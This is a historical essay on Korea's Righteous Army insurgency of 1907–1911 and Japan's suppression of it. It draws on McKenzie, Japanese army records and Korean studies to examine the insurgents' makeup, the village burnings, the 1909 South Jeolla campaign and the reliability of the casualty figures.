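| Occupation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peasants | 1,752 | 78.7% |
| Discharged soldiers | 152 | 6.8% |
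| Merchants | 84 | 3.8% |
| Labourers and unemployed | 80 | 3.6% |
| Hunters | 78 | 3.5% |
| Scholars and teachers | 20 | 0.9% |
| Craftsmen | 19 | 0.9% |
| Fishermen | 2 | 0.1% |
| Other | 40 | 1.8% |

Only 65 of these men were *yangban*, the hereditary gentry who had led the earlier risings. Nine of the 13 band leaders in the group were commoners.

The table probably exaggerates the peasants' share, because farmers had more reason to surrender. They had fields to return to, while mutinous soldiers had more to fear from the Japanese and hunters had to give up their guns. The table is also a poor guide to Jeolla. According to the Suncheon history, only 65 of the 5,129 insurgents who had surrendered to the police by October 1908 did so in South Jeolla. Still, peasants would have been the majority even if soldiers and hunters were two or three times as common among the men still fighting as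 in the table. By 1908 the trained soldiers were a small minority.

### From the central mountains to Jeolla

The first bands after the disbandment gathered in mountains eighty to ninety miles east of Seoul. By early September the uprising had spread through the eastern provinces, from near Busan in the south to north of the capital. Chuncheon, in Gangwon, rose somewhat later than its neighbours. O Yeong-seop, in *Chuncheon Righteous Army Movement in 1907*, describes this rising as a protest against both the abdication and the disbandment, and as a successor to the town's revolt over the topknot decree eleven years earlier. Hamgyeong followed in November. Koreans in exile joined in July 1908, when about a thousand men entered from Russian territory, two hundred of them under An Jung-geun, according to Park Min-young.

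Jeolla had done little in the first two risings. The Suncheon history puts Jeolla's share at 25% of clashes and 24.7% of the insurgents engaged in 1908, rising to 46.6% and 59.9% in 1909. The share rose mostly because fighting declined elsewhere. If these shares apply to the Japanese army's national totals, Jeolla had about 360 clashes in 1908 and 420 in 1909, while the number in the rest of the country fell from about 1,090 to 480.

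The bands were also getting smaller. The Japanese army's figures imply an average of 137 insurgents per clash in the last five months of 1907, 48 in 1908 and 29 in 1909. The 1909 average was higher in Jeolla than elsewhere. Most of the 16 known leaders around Suncheon were local men, and they typically took up arms in early 1908. Suncheon City suggests that groups of a few dozen suited the fighting because they forced the Japanese to spread out.

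### What the insurgents wanted

A Japanese army history of 1913 divided the insurgents into discontented soldiers, local gentry who disliked the new government, ambitious men who joined disturbances others had started, and bandits who used the Righteous Army name. It concluded that all of them wanted fame or profit and that none cared about emperor or country. Some bandits certainly did use the name, but a desire for fame or profit does not explain why so many men kept joining a war with such poor prospects, and the insurgents gave other reasons in their own documents.

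Righteous Army appeals and proclamations constantly invoked loyalty to the throne. Yi Seong-taek, one of Hong Beom-do's officers, issued an appeal listing Japan's crimes from the invasion of 1592 to Gojong's abdication. He called on "twenty million compatriots" to recover a five-hundred-year-old dynasty. A proclamation that McKenzie translated promises to kill Itō, Yi Wan-yong and every other "rebel against our Emperor". It also praises Yi Jun, one of Gojong's envoys to The Hague, for cutting open his stomach in front of the foreign nations. Yi Jun had died in The Hague in July 1907, probably of illness, but many Koreans believed he had killed himself this way.

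Anger at collaborators was at least as strong as anger at Japan. Koreans in America circulated a manifesto called "explosive thunder", addressed to their countrymen who worked with the Japanese. In it they promised to cut off the collaborators' heads and divide their flesh into twenty million pieces, one for each Korean to eat, and warned that even this would not be enough. McKenzie printed part of the manifesto in his first book but left it out of the second.

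Economic grievances were older. Some historians date the uprising from 1904, when Korean peasants and labourers clashed with the Japanese army over the land it had taken for railways and bases, the forced haulage of its supplies, and the arrival of Japanese workers. That September, Japanese soldiers shot three Koreans for obstructing the military railway near Seoul, though nobody recorded the men's aims. By 1908 McKenzie was accusing Japan of the wholesale theft of peasants' property. Petitioners from the southern provinces complained to Itō that Japan had drained the profits from "province after province and district after district".

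The petitioners did not oppose reform, or even Japanese advice about it. In the same petition, they told Itō that if he would ask the emperor to punish the traitors, support schools and help choose capable officials, every Korean would think well of him, and Korea, China and Japan could stand together. Otherwise, they threatened to destroy Japan's railways and settlements.

Many insurgents also hoped for foreign help. According to the proclamation, Korea had ten million strong men against eight thousand Japanese soldiers, and "how can one man kill a thousand?" When Japan sent more troops, the rebels would ask the foreign consuls to send theirs. If the consuls refused, the rebels would accept death ("let us die").

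These appeals spread further than the bands could travel. The *Daehan Maeil Sinbo*, a newspaper run by the English journalist Ernest Bethell, sold more than 13,000 copies a day. Its editorials opposed the armed struggle as hopeless, but in late 1907 it printed insurgent manifestos in full four times. Yi Byeong-chae, a staff officer who gave a statement to the Japanese, said that many men had joined after reading them. He described one regular reader who became enraged over the paper's editorials, called for drink and then enlisted. Yi may have exaggerated, because the Japanese authorities wanted to silence Bethell and needed such evidence, but the manifestos probably did recruit some men.

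### Did Gojong encourage them?

Gojong publicly opposed the insurgents. In January 1905 he ordered the government to pay 183,750 won to the families of Japanese whom "bandits" had killed. That June he dismissed two magistrates for standing by while insurgents murdered Iljinhoe members, and sent troops against the bands. In October he declared that such men did not deserve the name Righteous Army when there was no invasion or civil war.

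All this happened before the protectorate treaty of November 1905, when he still hoped to keep Japan's goodwill. His public orders after the treaty reveal little, because Japan could largely dictate them.

Yi In-yeong and Heo Wi, who led the army that tried to march on Seoul, reportedly acted on secret edicts from Gojong. O Yeong-seop argues that Gojong was behind their alliance, and that it could not have supported itself without money from him or his courtiers. This would fit with Gojong's secret dispatch of envoys to The Hague. But leaders also had a reason to invent such edicts, since the deposed emperor's backing would help them recruit. The officer whom McKenzie questioned at Yanggeun said instead that the money came from a rich man in each place.

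Gojong or people close to him probably encouraged some of the leaders, but there is much less reason to think he directed the uprising. Most of the village bands in Jeolla and the hunters of Hamgyeong would have had reasons to fight without an edict.

### The march on Seoul

The insurgents' only attempt to form a national army began in the autumn of 1907. Yi In-yeong, a Confucian scholar and veteran of the 1895–96 rising, took command of bands in Gangwon after hesitating for days because his father was ill. His force had about 2,000 men when it reached Jipyeong and Yanggeun around 20 October, and bands from other provinces joined it. In December the leaders formed an alliance in the name of all thirteen provinces. Yi became commander-in-chief, and Heo Wi, a former senior judge, became his chief strategist. They planned to march into Seoul from Yangju, just north of the city, and attack the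 Residency-General.

Yi and Heo had already drafted appeals to the foreign consulates around October. They wanted the powers to recognise the Righteous Army as a belligerent, or one side in a war. Recognition would have given captured insurgents a claim to treatment as prisoners of war and required other countries to stay neutral. Japan took the opposite legal position. In a public notice, General Hasegawa called the insurgents lawbreakers who opposed their own sovereign, and said the emperor of Korea had charged him with stamping them out.

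An envoy took the appeal into Seoul, but no government granted it. Governments normally recognised rebels only if they held territory and had an organised authority over it, and the alliance had neither. The powers were also unlikely to offend Japan over a protectorate they had already accepted.

In January 1908 Heo Wi led about 300 men to within some 12 kilometres of the East Gate. The main force did not arrive in time, and Japanese troops drove them back. Late that month Yi learned that his father had died. He handed over command to Heo and went home to observe the long mourning that Confucian duty required of a son. The alliance broke up, and its bands went back to fighting separately. After the Japanese captured him in 1909, Yi defended his decision by saying that a man who failed his parents also failed his country.

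The army would probably not have taken Seoul even if Yi had stayed, though his departure is the most famous part of the story. Its main body had failed to join the advance party, which, in the usual chronology, had already been defeated when he left.

Most accounts give the alliance 10,000 men, a figure best understood as a count of supporters, many of whom never reached Yangju. Adding up the men whom the various leaders claimed to command could well produce such a total. Kim repeats the figure, which would mean that the alliance grew fivefold in two months of marching and recruiting in early winter. A force of 10,000 in one place would have needed food for all its men, and it would have been more than seventy times the size of the average band that the Japanese army met in those months. The only force known to have come near Seoul had 300 men.

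Critics of the alliance say it excluded commoners. Its commanders were scholars and gentry, and neither Hong Beom-do nor Sin Dol-seok, the two most famous commoner leaders, took part. Kim doubts that anyone kept them out. Sin was fighting in Gyeongsang, in the south-east, and could not have arrived by the deadline, as the historian Kim Sun-deok has argued. Hong had only taken up arms in November, at the other end of the country, and the headquarters may not have heard of him. Kim also thinks it unlikely that leaders appealing to twenty million compatriots would have turned away troops because their commander was a commoner.

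The last argument is weak, since many movements have appealed to everyone but reserved command for a few. The first two are stronger, and Min Geung-ho, a sergeant, did join with his men from Wonju. The gentry clearly dominated the alliance, but the absence of Hong and Sin is poor evidence that it had a rule against commoners.

### Villages, collaborators and settlers

A band lived off the district it was in. Besides accepting gifts from rich supporters, some leaders demanded taxes. In their proclamations, they called it treason to pay a government of traitors and told people to pay the Righteous Army instead. Kim Sun-deok sees in this the beginnings of an idea of citizenship, with rights and duties. Kim Yong-chan suspects that the bands mainly wanted to get the money and keep it from the government.

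When gifts and taxes were not enough, the insurgents took things. As early as 1905, Korean newspapers complained that self-styled Righteous Armies seized cash, crops and weapons and were no better than robbers. At Yanggeun, McKenzie listened through the night as insurgents argued in the street with townspeople who would not let them in for fear of Japanese reprisals. In a nearby village, the insurgents suspected the villagers of betraying them. Villagers elsewhere told him that the fighters were strangers from the eastern hills who had nothing to do with them. They had good reason to tell a foreigner this, whichever side they supported, but the fighters he met later confirmed it.

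All this fits poorly with the officer's claim that every Korean was keeping watch for him. Support was probably stronger in Jeolla, where the bands were local. Even there, in April 1908, An Gyu-hong and other insurgents executed a fellow leader, Kang Yong-eon, who had come from Gangwon. By the usual account, Kang had been preying on villagers.

The bands treated the Iljinhoe as an enemy second only to the Japanese. They had been killing its members around Jipyeong and Yanggeun since June 1905. Iljinhoe members cut off their topknots when they joined, so short hair alone could mark a man as a collaborator. One of the servants McKenzie hired for his journey backed out because his hair was short and he had heard that the rebels were killing everyone without a topknot. From late 1907 the Iljinhoe organised self-defence groups. Insurgents also attacked Korean officials and police, and burned public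 buildings.

Japanese civilians were targets too, especially landowners in South Jeolla. In May 1909 fifteen insurgents near Suncheon killed a Japanese mail carrier and took what he was carrying. The proclamation that McKenzie translated asks readers "not to kill any innocent persons" but a few lines later promises to kill "all the Japanese" in Seoul, so its writers evidently did not consider settlers innocent.

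## How did Japan fight the insurgents?

Japanese troops usually won when they met the Righteous Armies, as they had near Yanggeun. But they struggled to find the bands, and to tell an insurgent from a farmer once he had put down his gun. In 1907 the army tried to solve this by punishing villages. From that winter it relied more and more on military police stationed in small posts, who later had thousands of Koreans serving under them. In the autumn of 1909 it surrounded the bands of South Jeolla, where neither method had worked, and searched the province house by house.

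### Reprisals by the regular army, 1907

Japan reinforced its single division in Korea with an infantry brigade, which Itō requested on 21 July 1907, two days after Gojong's abdication, and a cavalry regiment in October. A close associate of Itō told McKenzie in Seoul that the people of the eastern mountains had seen few or no Japanese soldiers and had no idea how strong Japan was, and that the army had to convince them.

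General Hasegawa issued a notice to the whole population, which McKenzie prints in full. Insurgents who had joined "from mistaken motives" would be pardoned if they repented and surrendered promptly. Anyone who seized an insurgent or reported one's whereabouts would receive a handsome reward. Those who joined wilfully, sheltered insurgents or hid weapons faced severe punishment, and their villages would be "held collectively responsible and punished with rigour".

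Japan had already imposed collective responsibility under the martial law of 1904, when each village had to answer for the telegraph lines within its bounds. Hasegawa now made a whole village liable if one man had left to fight or one household had hidden a rifle. He specified neither the penalty nor a procedure for deciding who was guilty, so in practice the officer who arrived with a column decided both.

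Shin Chang-u (2022), in a study of how Japanese newspapers portrayed Koreans as "rioters", writes that Hasegawa announced "punitive" sweeps to the Korean people in September 1907, probably in the same notice. Shin treats the announcement as the trigger for the killing of prisoners, the burning of villages and sexual violence. But some of the burning probably came first. McKenzie, who reached the ruins of Jecheon in mid-September, wrote that it had been a busy town a month earlier. Hasegawa may have been announcing as policy something his soldiers had already begun.

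### Icheon and Jecheon

On his way to find the insurgents, McKenzie kept hearing that the Japanese had burned many villages near Icheon, south-east of Seoul, so he went there. He saw one village after another in ashes from a mountain pass above the town. The first he rode into had had seventy or eighty houses, and no wall was left standing. Even the jars of winter food and the earthen fireplaces lay in pieces. The crops were ripe, but the villagers had no time to harvest them because they had to build shelters before the cold came.

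Residents of one village said that insurgents from the eastern hills had torn up telegraph poles nearby, fought a party of Japanese soldiers and fallen back. The soldiers then marched into the village and seven others. They said that people who could have watched for the insurgents and stopped them, but did not, were no different from insurgents. They took what they wanted and set fire to the houses. According to the villagers, the soldiers shot an old man who clung to a soldier's foot and begged them to spare his house so that he could die in it. They also shot a young man who had raised his knife to sharpen it while cutting grass, and another who ran into the flames to save his family records.

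A man of higher rank than the rest asked McKenzie what use there was in rebuilding. His family's genealogy had burned, and he now considered himself "without a name". McKenzie found this view common in Chungcheong, a province proud of its old families.

Soldiers had destroyed nearly half of the villages along his road to Chungju, where the Japanese directed operations for the district. On the next day's journey, across the mountains to Jecheon, the proportion rose to four-fifths. He estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people in this small area had fled to the hills because they had lost their homes or were afraid of the troops.

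Jecheon (Chee-chong in McKenzie's spelling) had been a town of two or three thousand people and a favourite resort of high officials. After insurgents drove out a small Japanese detachment, reinforcements retook the area and burned the town as an example. McKenzie was told that the soldiers tended the fires and piled up everything that would burn. They left only an image of Buddha and the magistrate's office. Five men, a woman and a child, all wounded, had stayed behind when the others fled, and they disappeared in the fire.

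People looked for whatever protection they could find. In Yanggeun, soldiers burned a few houses but spared one nearby that flew a Christian cross. Soon nearly every door on the main street had a red paper cross, supplied by an elder of the local Catholic church.

The Japanese colonel at Chungju told McKenzie that he was fighting mere robbers and that there was nothing to see. He said two bodies of troops would advance from either side of the disturbed district, form a ring and drive the insurgents towards the centre. But his maps showed that the Japanese did not yet hold the country between Jecheon and Wonju. McKenzie took his pack ponies through this gap and eventually found the insurgents at Yanggeun. Any band that knew the hills could presumably have escaped through the same gap.

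### How far to trust the accounts

McKenzie saw and photographed the ruins, but he did not see soldiers set the fires and relied on the inhabitants' accounts of how the villages burned. The physical evidence is strong. It is hard to think of who else would have burned dozens of villages along those roads, and a prominent Japanese figure in Seoul had told him beforehand that the army meant to make an impression.

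He had also set out as a sceptic. He had accompanied a Japanese army in the war with Russia and admired its discipline, and in Seoul he had laughed at the refugees' worst stories. Even after meeting victims of rape, he judged that such attacks were not numerous and that only exceptional parties of troops committed them, though fear of them drove a great many women into the hills. A writer who only wanted to discredit the army would probably have left out that judgement and his earlier admiration.

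His estimates of the share of villages burned are less useful, because he chose his route by asking where villages were being burned. Half or four-fifths of the villages on those roads may have been burned, but those figures can't be applied to the rest of Korea. The stories of individual deaths depend on villagers who had good reason to present themselves as harmless, though the insurgents confirmed the villagers' claim that they had taken no part in the fighting.

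Lone (1991), in *The Japanese Annexation of Korea 1910*, notes from British Foreign Office files that McKenzie telegraphed an account to the *Daily Mail* on 21 September 1907, but the paper held it back out of consideration for Britain's alliance with Japan. The lack of similar reports in the British press is therefore not evidence against him.

His most serious charge is that in many fights Japanese troops killed the wounded and those who surrendered. At the site of the skirmish near Yanggeun, villagers told him that soldiers had bayoneted two wounded insurgents who lay unarmed on the ground, and he heard other stories like it. He added that Japanese reports of engagements often gave the number of Koreans killed but mentioned no wounded or prisoners.

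Later Japanese figures also suggest that troops killed wounded men and prisoners. Lone cites a count for 1908 with about eight insurgents killed for every one captured. In most wars the wounded outnumber the dead, and many of them are captured. The insurgents carried off some of their wounded (McKenzie treated three of them himself), and officers may have exaggerated their kills. But these explanations would have to account for a very large gap, and the killing of wounded men and prisoners was probably common.

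The Japanese also accused the insurgents of atrocities. According to a telegram from Tokyo of 9 September, printed in the Gisborne Times' *Korean Insurgents* (1907), the insurgents had given up organised resistance and begun to destroy railways and telegraphs. The telegram also reported that they had tortured and killed seventeen unarmed Japanese, and that men and women had mutilated the bodies. In his notice, Hasegawa accuses the insurgents of murdering peaceful Koreans and foreigners, robbing them and burning their property.

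The killing of Japanese civilians is easy to believe, given what the insurgents had promised in their own proclamation. The torture is much harder to assess, because the telegram gives no place, name or witness. Shin found that most Japanese coverage of the fighting consisted of telegrams from Seoul based on what the Garrison Army released, and that papers in Tokyo and the provinces printed much the same ones. Headlines about slaughtered Japanese settlers appeared repeatedly. Similar reports in other newspapers would therefore add little evidence, since they usually came from the army too.

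### What the burning achieved

McKenzie thought the policy was futile. He believed it turned hundreds of quiet families into rebels and left a hatred that would take generations to remove. The uprising spread in the following months, and most of the men who surrendered in 1908 were peasants. This fits his view, although peasants had many other reasons to fight by then.

The reprisals also frightened people, as the army intended. The townspeople of Yanggeun had tried to keep the insurgents out because they feared reprisals. Such fear made life harder for the bands, but it did not reveal where they were. People who had fled into the hills could not inform on anyone, even if they wanted the reward.

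### From columns to small posts

According to the gendarmerie's records, large columns struggled to catch the insurgents. When troops chased a band south, it reappeared in the north, and when they drove it from a village, it disappeared into the hills. The insurgents also looked like everyone else. The army therefore stopped concentrating its men and spread them out in the smallest units it could manage.

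In October 1907 Hasegawa complained to Terauchi, the war minister, that one regiment now occupied fifty or sixty separate places. He blamed this dispersal for recent rampages by ordinary soldiers in Pyongyang, Uiju and elsewhere. Officers normally supervised infantry privates closely, but a few dozen men in a remote county had much less supervision. Hasegawa wanted to concentrate the troops again to restore discipline, but that would have given the countryside back to the insurgent bands.

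Itō and his military attaché, Murata Atsushi, favoured using the gendarmerie (military police) instead. In early October, the army's leaders agreed to stop sending troops from Japan and to enlarge the gendarmerie. Gendarmes could work in small detachments with less loss of discipline than regular troops. Another reason was that the Japanese army was reorganising after the war with Russia and had difficulty deciding which soldiers it could spare. Merging the Japanese consular police into the Korean police saved the Residency-General more than 400,000 yen, which helped pay for the expansion.

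The gendarmerie grew from 288 men to 782 in October 1907, and to about 2,000 by March 1908. By the last quarter of 1908 it was fighting more engagements than the Garrison Army.

| | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese gendarmes | 284 | 797 | 2,398 | 2,431 |
| Korean auxiliary gendarmes | – | – | 4,234 | 4,392 |

Regular soldiers stayed in the campaign but began to work more like gendarmes. According to the Suncheon history, the 14th Infantry Regiment split into fifteen units in early February 1908 and concentrated on South Jeolla. They killed about 750 insurgents, including the leaders Gi Sam-yeon, Kim Jun and Kim Yul, and captured about 700.

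The regiment had excellent maps. *The Battle Maps in the Journal of Armed Forces of Japanese Army* (2012), a study of the unit's war diary, found that its officers used hand copies of a secret 1:50,000 survey of Korea. The study credits these maps with the army's overwhelming success in the region. They must have reduced the insurgents' advantage in knowing the ground, but the Japanese still needed Koreans to tell them which villagers belonged to a band.

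### The auxiliary gendarmes

The Japanese army at first used Koreans on a small scale. From September 1907 until the following February, parties of 50 to 100 Korean policemen served under its command. In November 1907 it also took 250 officers and men from the one Korean guard battalion it had not disbanded, and sent them around the country in small groups as guides, interpreters and secret agents.

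The insurgency grew again in the spring of 1908. Shin connects this partly with the killing of Durham Stevens, an American who had advised the Korean government on Japan's behalf. Two Koreans shot him in San Francisco in March, and the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* covered the news at length. Itō asked Tokyo for two more infantry regiments, which arrived in May. On 2 May a meeting at the Residency-General agreed to recruit many more Koreans.

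Akashi, who commanded the gendarmerie, wanted about 4,000 local recruits. He had toured Taiwan, then a new Japanese colony, and French Indochina in 1896, and he often cited the French example in his letters to Terauchi. Local recruits knew the country and its customs. They were also cheap, and the Korean government would pay for them.

Akashi also told Itō that the scheme would provide work for soldiers from the disbanded army. Any who joined the gendarmerie would not be fighting for the insurgents.

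The officials disagreed about who should command the recruits. Matsui Shigeru, the Japanese head of the Korean police bureau, wanted them to serve with Korean patrolmen. Akashi thought it dangerous to ignore the ratio of Koreans to Japanese in an armed force, and wanted his own men to watch the recruits. Itō sided with Akashi, mainly because hiring enough Japanese police inspectors to supervise them would have cost too much.

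The gendarmerie took on more than 3,000 auxiliaries in June 1908 and had some 4,300 by August. Over the same two months its posts increased from just over 200 to 453, and later to about 500. Each post had about fifteen men on average, with nearly two Koreans to every Japanese. The auxiliaries mainly gave Akashi the dense surveillance network he had spoken of. A band could no longer count on being a long march from the nearest enemy, and each post had men who could talk to the neighbours and notice a stranger.

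The loyalty of the auxiliary gendarmes was doubtful. The historian Cho Jae-gon, in an article on the suppression of the Righteous Armies, found many cases of them running away. They also quarrelled with the Korean police over authority, and in June 1908 the Korean cabinet took the matter to Itō. The system kept working despite the desertions. The gendarmerie had slightly more auxiliaries in 1909 than in 1908, so it was evidently able to replace the men it lost.

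Cho also stresses the role of informers. The Korean government and the Residency-General sent out spies, offered large rewards and punished people who had helped the insurgents. Township heads, village heads and ordinary residents passed on information. Insurgents targeted informers and killed many of them.

### Pardons

In December 1907 an imperial edict turned Hasegawa's offer of pardon into a regular programme. Commissioners went to each province to persuade insurgents to surrender, and garrisons, gendarmes, police and county offices accepted those who did. By October 1908 they had recorded 8,728 surrenders, according to the Suncheon history.

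That is a large number for a movement whose bands averaged fewer than fifty men in 1908, though some of these men may have returned to fighting. In May 1908 the *Yomiuri*, a Tokyo newspaper, complained that rebels submitted in the morning and rioted again in the evening. Shin quotes the editorial to show how the paper's tone had changed. In July 1907 it had called on Japan to soothe the Koreans, although it also supported a show of force. The 1908 editorial compared the insurgents to flies that kept coming back when brushed away, and it demanded the severest measures.

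The programme failed almost completely in South Jeolla. The police station at Suncheon, which became the most active district in the province, took in only 14 men.

### The village self-defence bands

From November 1907 the Korean interior ministry tried to make villages police themselves. Each township was to form a self-defence band, which would survey the households and collect privately owned weapons under the supervision of Japanese soldiers and police. If this had worked, it would have given the Japanese informants in every village at almost no cost.

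Relying on the Iljinhoe to organise and run the bands was probably the ministry's worst mistake. Most villagers detested the society, and joining one of its bands made a man a target. Insurgents and Christians obstructed the scheme, and by the end of 1908 the bands had stopped functioning.

In the town of Naju, in South Jeolla, even people unsympathetic to the insurgents could be reluctant to help fight them. The town's leading families of hereditary clerks had organised a rising in 1896 but stayed out of the one after 1907. They would have been natural allies for the Residency-General, but Ha Won-ho, a historian of the town, finds that the self-defence bands made little progress there. In February 1909 the clerks' families instead set up a county association, whose declared aims were education, industry, the moral improvement of the ignorant and cordial foreign relations.

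The Japanese had similar trouble with the township heads they wanted as the lowest level of their administration. Respectable men avoided the post because insurgents regularly came to its holders for money. The auxiliary gendarmes did better than the self-defence bands, partly because they drew wages and lived in armed posts, while villagers who joined the bands still had to sleep at home.

### Why Jeolla held out

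In June 1908 the Garrison Army's chief of staff, Muta Keikurō, predicted that the army would have the resistance under control that month or the next. The fighting declined in most of the country from then on, but in South Jeolla it peaked in 1909.

One explanation, from the abstract of a Korean study on Happycampus, a site for academic papers, is that the insurgents in Jeolla had learned from the disasters of the first year. Early bands had relied on numbers against modern rifles and lost thousands of men. Former soldiers whom the Japanese had driven south then joined the local Jeolla bands, trained them, looked for Western guns and avoided large battles. Above all, the bands kept on good terms with the residents, who supplied them with food and information.

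In April 1909 the Japanese sent two battalions, from Gwangju and Namwon, after An Gyu-hong, whose band operated around Suncheon and Boseong. After failing to catch him, they moved two more companies into the Suncheon area from neighbouring provinces. In May the police chiefs of South Jeolla met and decided to send disguised scouts to find the bases of An and three other leaders, Jeon Hae-san, Sim Nam-il and Yang Sang-gi. According to the Suncheon history, none of these measures had enough effect.

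### The southern campaign of 1909

Japan formed a temporary force of two infantry regiments in May 1909 because the 14th Regiment could not subdue Jeolla alone. Each battalion drew men from four different regiments. The force reached Korea in June and in September began what the Japanese called the Great Punitive Campaign against the Rioters of Southern Korea. Shin writes that they saw the empire's prestige at stake. The navy also took part, presumably to stop insurgents from escaping by sea.

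The campaign covered South Jeolla and lasted about two months. The force was no larger than the reinforcements Japan had sent to the whole country in 1907, but it operated in a single province. Police reported 1,013 active insurgents there in September, more than half of them in the Suncheon police district.

The authorities also drew up registers of every man between 20 and 60, which soldiers and police could demand to see at any time. Earlier columns had failed because insurgents could hide their guns, pick up hoes and pass as villagers. Now a patrol could compare the men it found in a house with the names on the register. A stranger had to explain why he was there, and a family had to explain why a son was missing.

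Hwang Hyeon, a Korean scholar who kept a chronicle of these years, wrote that the soldiers advanced by separate routes and surrounded an area as if spreading a net. They searched every village and house, and immediately killed anyone who seemed even slightly suspicious. The authorities also encouraged people to inform on the insurgents, and Cho notes that in some areas they did this effectively through meetings of township heads.

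The Japanese captured An Gyu-hong on 25 September, according to Suncheon City's list of local leaders. They captured Jo Gyeong-won and 16 of his men the same day, and Park Dong-ju and 25 followers four days later. Im Chang-mo died fighting in October. Between 15 October and 8 November, four more leaders from the Suncheon area surrendered, two of them with their remaining men. Another leader, Kang Ui-yeon, was still at large there in November.

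The Suncheon history gives the total as about 500 insurgents killed and 2,000 captured, but the police estimated that there were only 1,013 active insurgents. Even if the police had missed half of the fighters, several hundred of the people killed or captured must not have been active insurgents. Some had probably fought earlier and gone home. Others may have fed or sheltered a band, or failed to convince a patrol that they were not insurgents.

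Hwang put the dead at several thousand. He had no way to count them, and the number may be too high. But he was describing everyone the troops killed, while the figure of 500 covers only insurgents who died in action. If soldiers shot villagers on suspicion, as he wrote, the true number of dead must be above 500.

The Japanese put about 600 of their prisoners to forced labour, widening the road along the south coast from Haenam to Hadong. People later called it the Rioters' Road.

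### The survivors

The Japanese believed only four or five of the principal leaders in South Jeolla had survived. One was Yi Gi-son, who escaped to Gando, a Korean-settled district across the Manchurian border. Things went badly there, so he came back and spent the rest of his life hiding in a mountain valley. Another, Kang Seung-u, fled to Namhae on the south coast, then returned home and lived in a cave with the help of a former pupil. The authorities found him in 1921, and he lost his life.

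Around the time of annexation, many insurgents from other parts of Korea also crossed into Manchuria or the Russian Far East, where they became the core of later independence forces. In 1912 Im Byeong-chan, a veteran of the 1906 rising, began to organise a secret army on Gojong's private orders, and some of the insurgents who had stayed behind joined it. It had 302 county representatives, many from Jeolla, before the Japanese discovered it in 1914.

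The remaining fighting within Korea moved north. According to Shin, the Japanese army modelled three sweeps of Hwanghae, the province north-west of Seoul, on its southern campaign. The first began in November 1910, three months after annexation, and the last ended in October 1911. Japan kept the two regiments in the south, under a rotation, until 1916.

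## How many died, and why did the insurgents lose?

The usual figure for Korean deaths in the uprising, 17,779, comes from the Garrison Army's own 1913 history of the campaign and covers March 1906 to June 1911. Kim Yong-chan reprints it with the army's other totals. The army counted 3,706 insurgents wounded and 2,139 captured. On its own side, it counted 136 dead and 277 wounded among soldiers, gendarmes and police.

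Nearly every figure for the fighting goes back to reports by Japanese officers about people they had just fought. After January 1908 the insurgents had no common headquarters to keep a separate count. But comparing the Japanese figures with one another reveals a good deal, including some things the army had no reason to publicize.

### Clashes and insurgents by year

| Period | Garrison Army | Gendarmerie | Korean police | All clashes | Insurgents engaged |
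|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 1907 | 223 (from October) | 10 (from October) | 4 (from October) | 323 | 44,116 |
| 1908 | 1,016 | 375 | 60 | 1,451 | 69,832 |
| 1909 | 291 | 575 | 32 | 898 | 25,763 |
| 1910 | 19 | 121 | 7 | 147 | 1,891 |
| January–June 1911 | – | – | – | 33 | 216 |
| Total | – | – | – | 2,852 | 141,818 |

Japan's regular army fought 70% of the clashes in 1908, and its gendarmes fought 64% of those in 1909. By 1911 the insurgent bands they met averaged six or seven people.

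The Suncheon history puts the number of insurgents who fought the Japanese at more than 140,000, which matches the total in the last column. But the Japanese army seems to have added up the insurgents its units met in each clash, so anyone who fought five times would be counted five times. A band of fifty that fought forty engagements, as Hong Beom-do's men did, would add 2,000 to the total.

Adding the dead, the captives and the 8,728 people who had surrendered by October 1908 gives a rough minimum of about 28,600 insurgents. Some people may have been counted twice, and some of the dead were probably not insurgents, but the sum also leaves out everyone who went home quietly or crossed the border. The number who fought at some point was probably in the tens of thousands, and well below 140,000.

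The first announcement of victory, a telegram from Seoul dated 2 October 1907, gave the final losses as 15 Japanese and 800 insurgents killed (*Korean Insurrection Quelled*, Gisborne Times, 1907). But by the Japanese army's later count, its forces had fought only 86 clashes by the end of September, and another 2,766 followed, or 97% of the total.

### Is 17,779 right?

The total fits the official figures from earlier in the war. In October 1908 Japan announced that its soldiers and gendarmes had killed 12,916 insurgents between July 1907 and August 1908, according to the Dominion's *Korean Insurgents* (1908). The Suncheon history cites a figure of 14,566 dead by November 1908 from a police file. For 1908 alone, Lone quotes a figure of 11,562 from the historian Ōe Shinobu, which would be 65% of all the deaths recorded in the army's history. Lone notes that the British ambassador in Tokyo reported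 slightly different numbers.

Later writers mostly round the same total. Shin gives about 18,000 dead, and the University of Central Arkansas gives more than 17,000. These figures probably all rest on the same field reports, so their agreement does little to confirm them. If officers exaggerated their kills, every total is too high.

The total may also be too low. If the police file is right, the total in the army's history includes at most 3,213 deaths across the whole country after November 1908. Hwang Hyeon guessed that several thousand people died in the southern campaign. If he was even roughly right, the army left out many of the people its soldiers shot in the villages. An army's count of dead insurgents would also exclude villagers who died of cold or hunger after soldiers burned their houses.

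The total of 17,779 is therefore best read as the number of Koreans whom Japanese units reported killing. It is good evidence of the scale of the killing, but its last three digits are unreliable.

Some popular accounts give more than 37,000 insurgents wounded, which is almost certainly the Japanese army's figure of 3,706 with a zero added. The larger number is still believable, because the Japanese forces had about two men wounded for each man killed, and at that rate 17,779 insurgent deaths would imply about 36,000 wounded. The 3,706 probably covers only the wounded whom the Japanese found or saw.

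### The Japanese dead

The announcement of October 1908 gave 169 Japanese dead in fourteen months, while the army's history gives 136 in more than five years. The University of Central Arkansas gives 150. The most likely explanation for the announcement's higher figure is that it included civilians, though this is a guess without a breakdown of the 169. The army's 136 were soldiers, gendarmes and police, but insurgents also killed settlers, and a single telegram of September 1907 reported seventeen unarmed Japanese dead.

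Both numbers are hard to reconcile with McKenzie's story that insurgents killed 48 Japanese soldiers in a narrow valley. That would be more than a third of all the deaths recorded in the army's history. An army can conceal the loss of a detachment for a while, but Japanese regiments recruited by region, and Shin shows that local newspapers followed their own regiments in Korea, so people at home would have noticed that 48 men were missing. The story was probably exaggerated as it spread.

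The better-documented insurgent successes were much smaller. An Gyu-hong led the most active band around Suncheon. Its most famous success, according to the Suncheon history, was a dawn attack on Japanese scouts at Ssangam market that killed three, including their commander. About a year earlier, the band had ambushed some gendarmes, killing two and badly wounding another. If these were the major successes of a leading band, 136 dead in five years is believable.

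### Eight dead for every prisoner

The 1908 announcement's figures give 76 insurgents killed for each Japanese killed, and the army history's figures give 131. The difference in weapons could produce such a ratio, especially when a large band stood and fought, but it does not explain why so few of the Koreans the Japanese shot were taken prisoner or counted as wounded. The army history records almost five insurgents killed for each one wounded.

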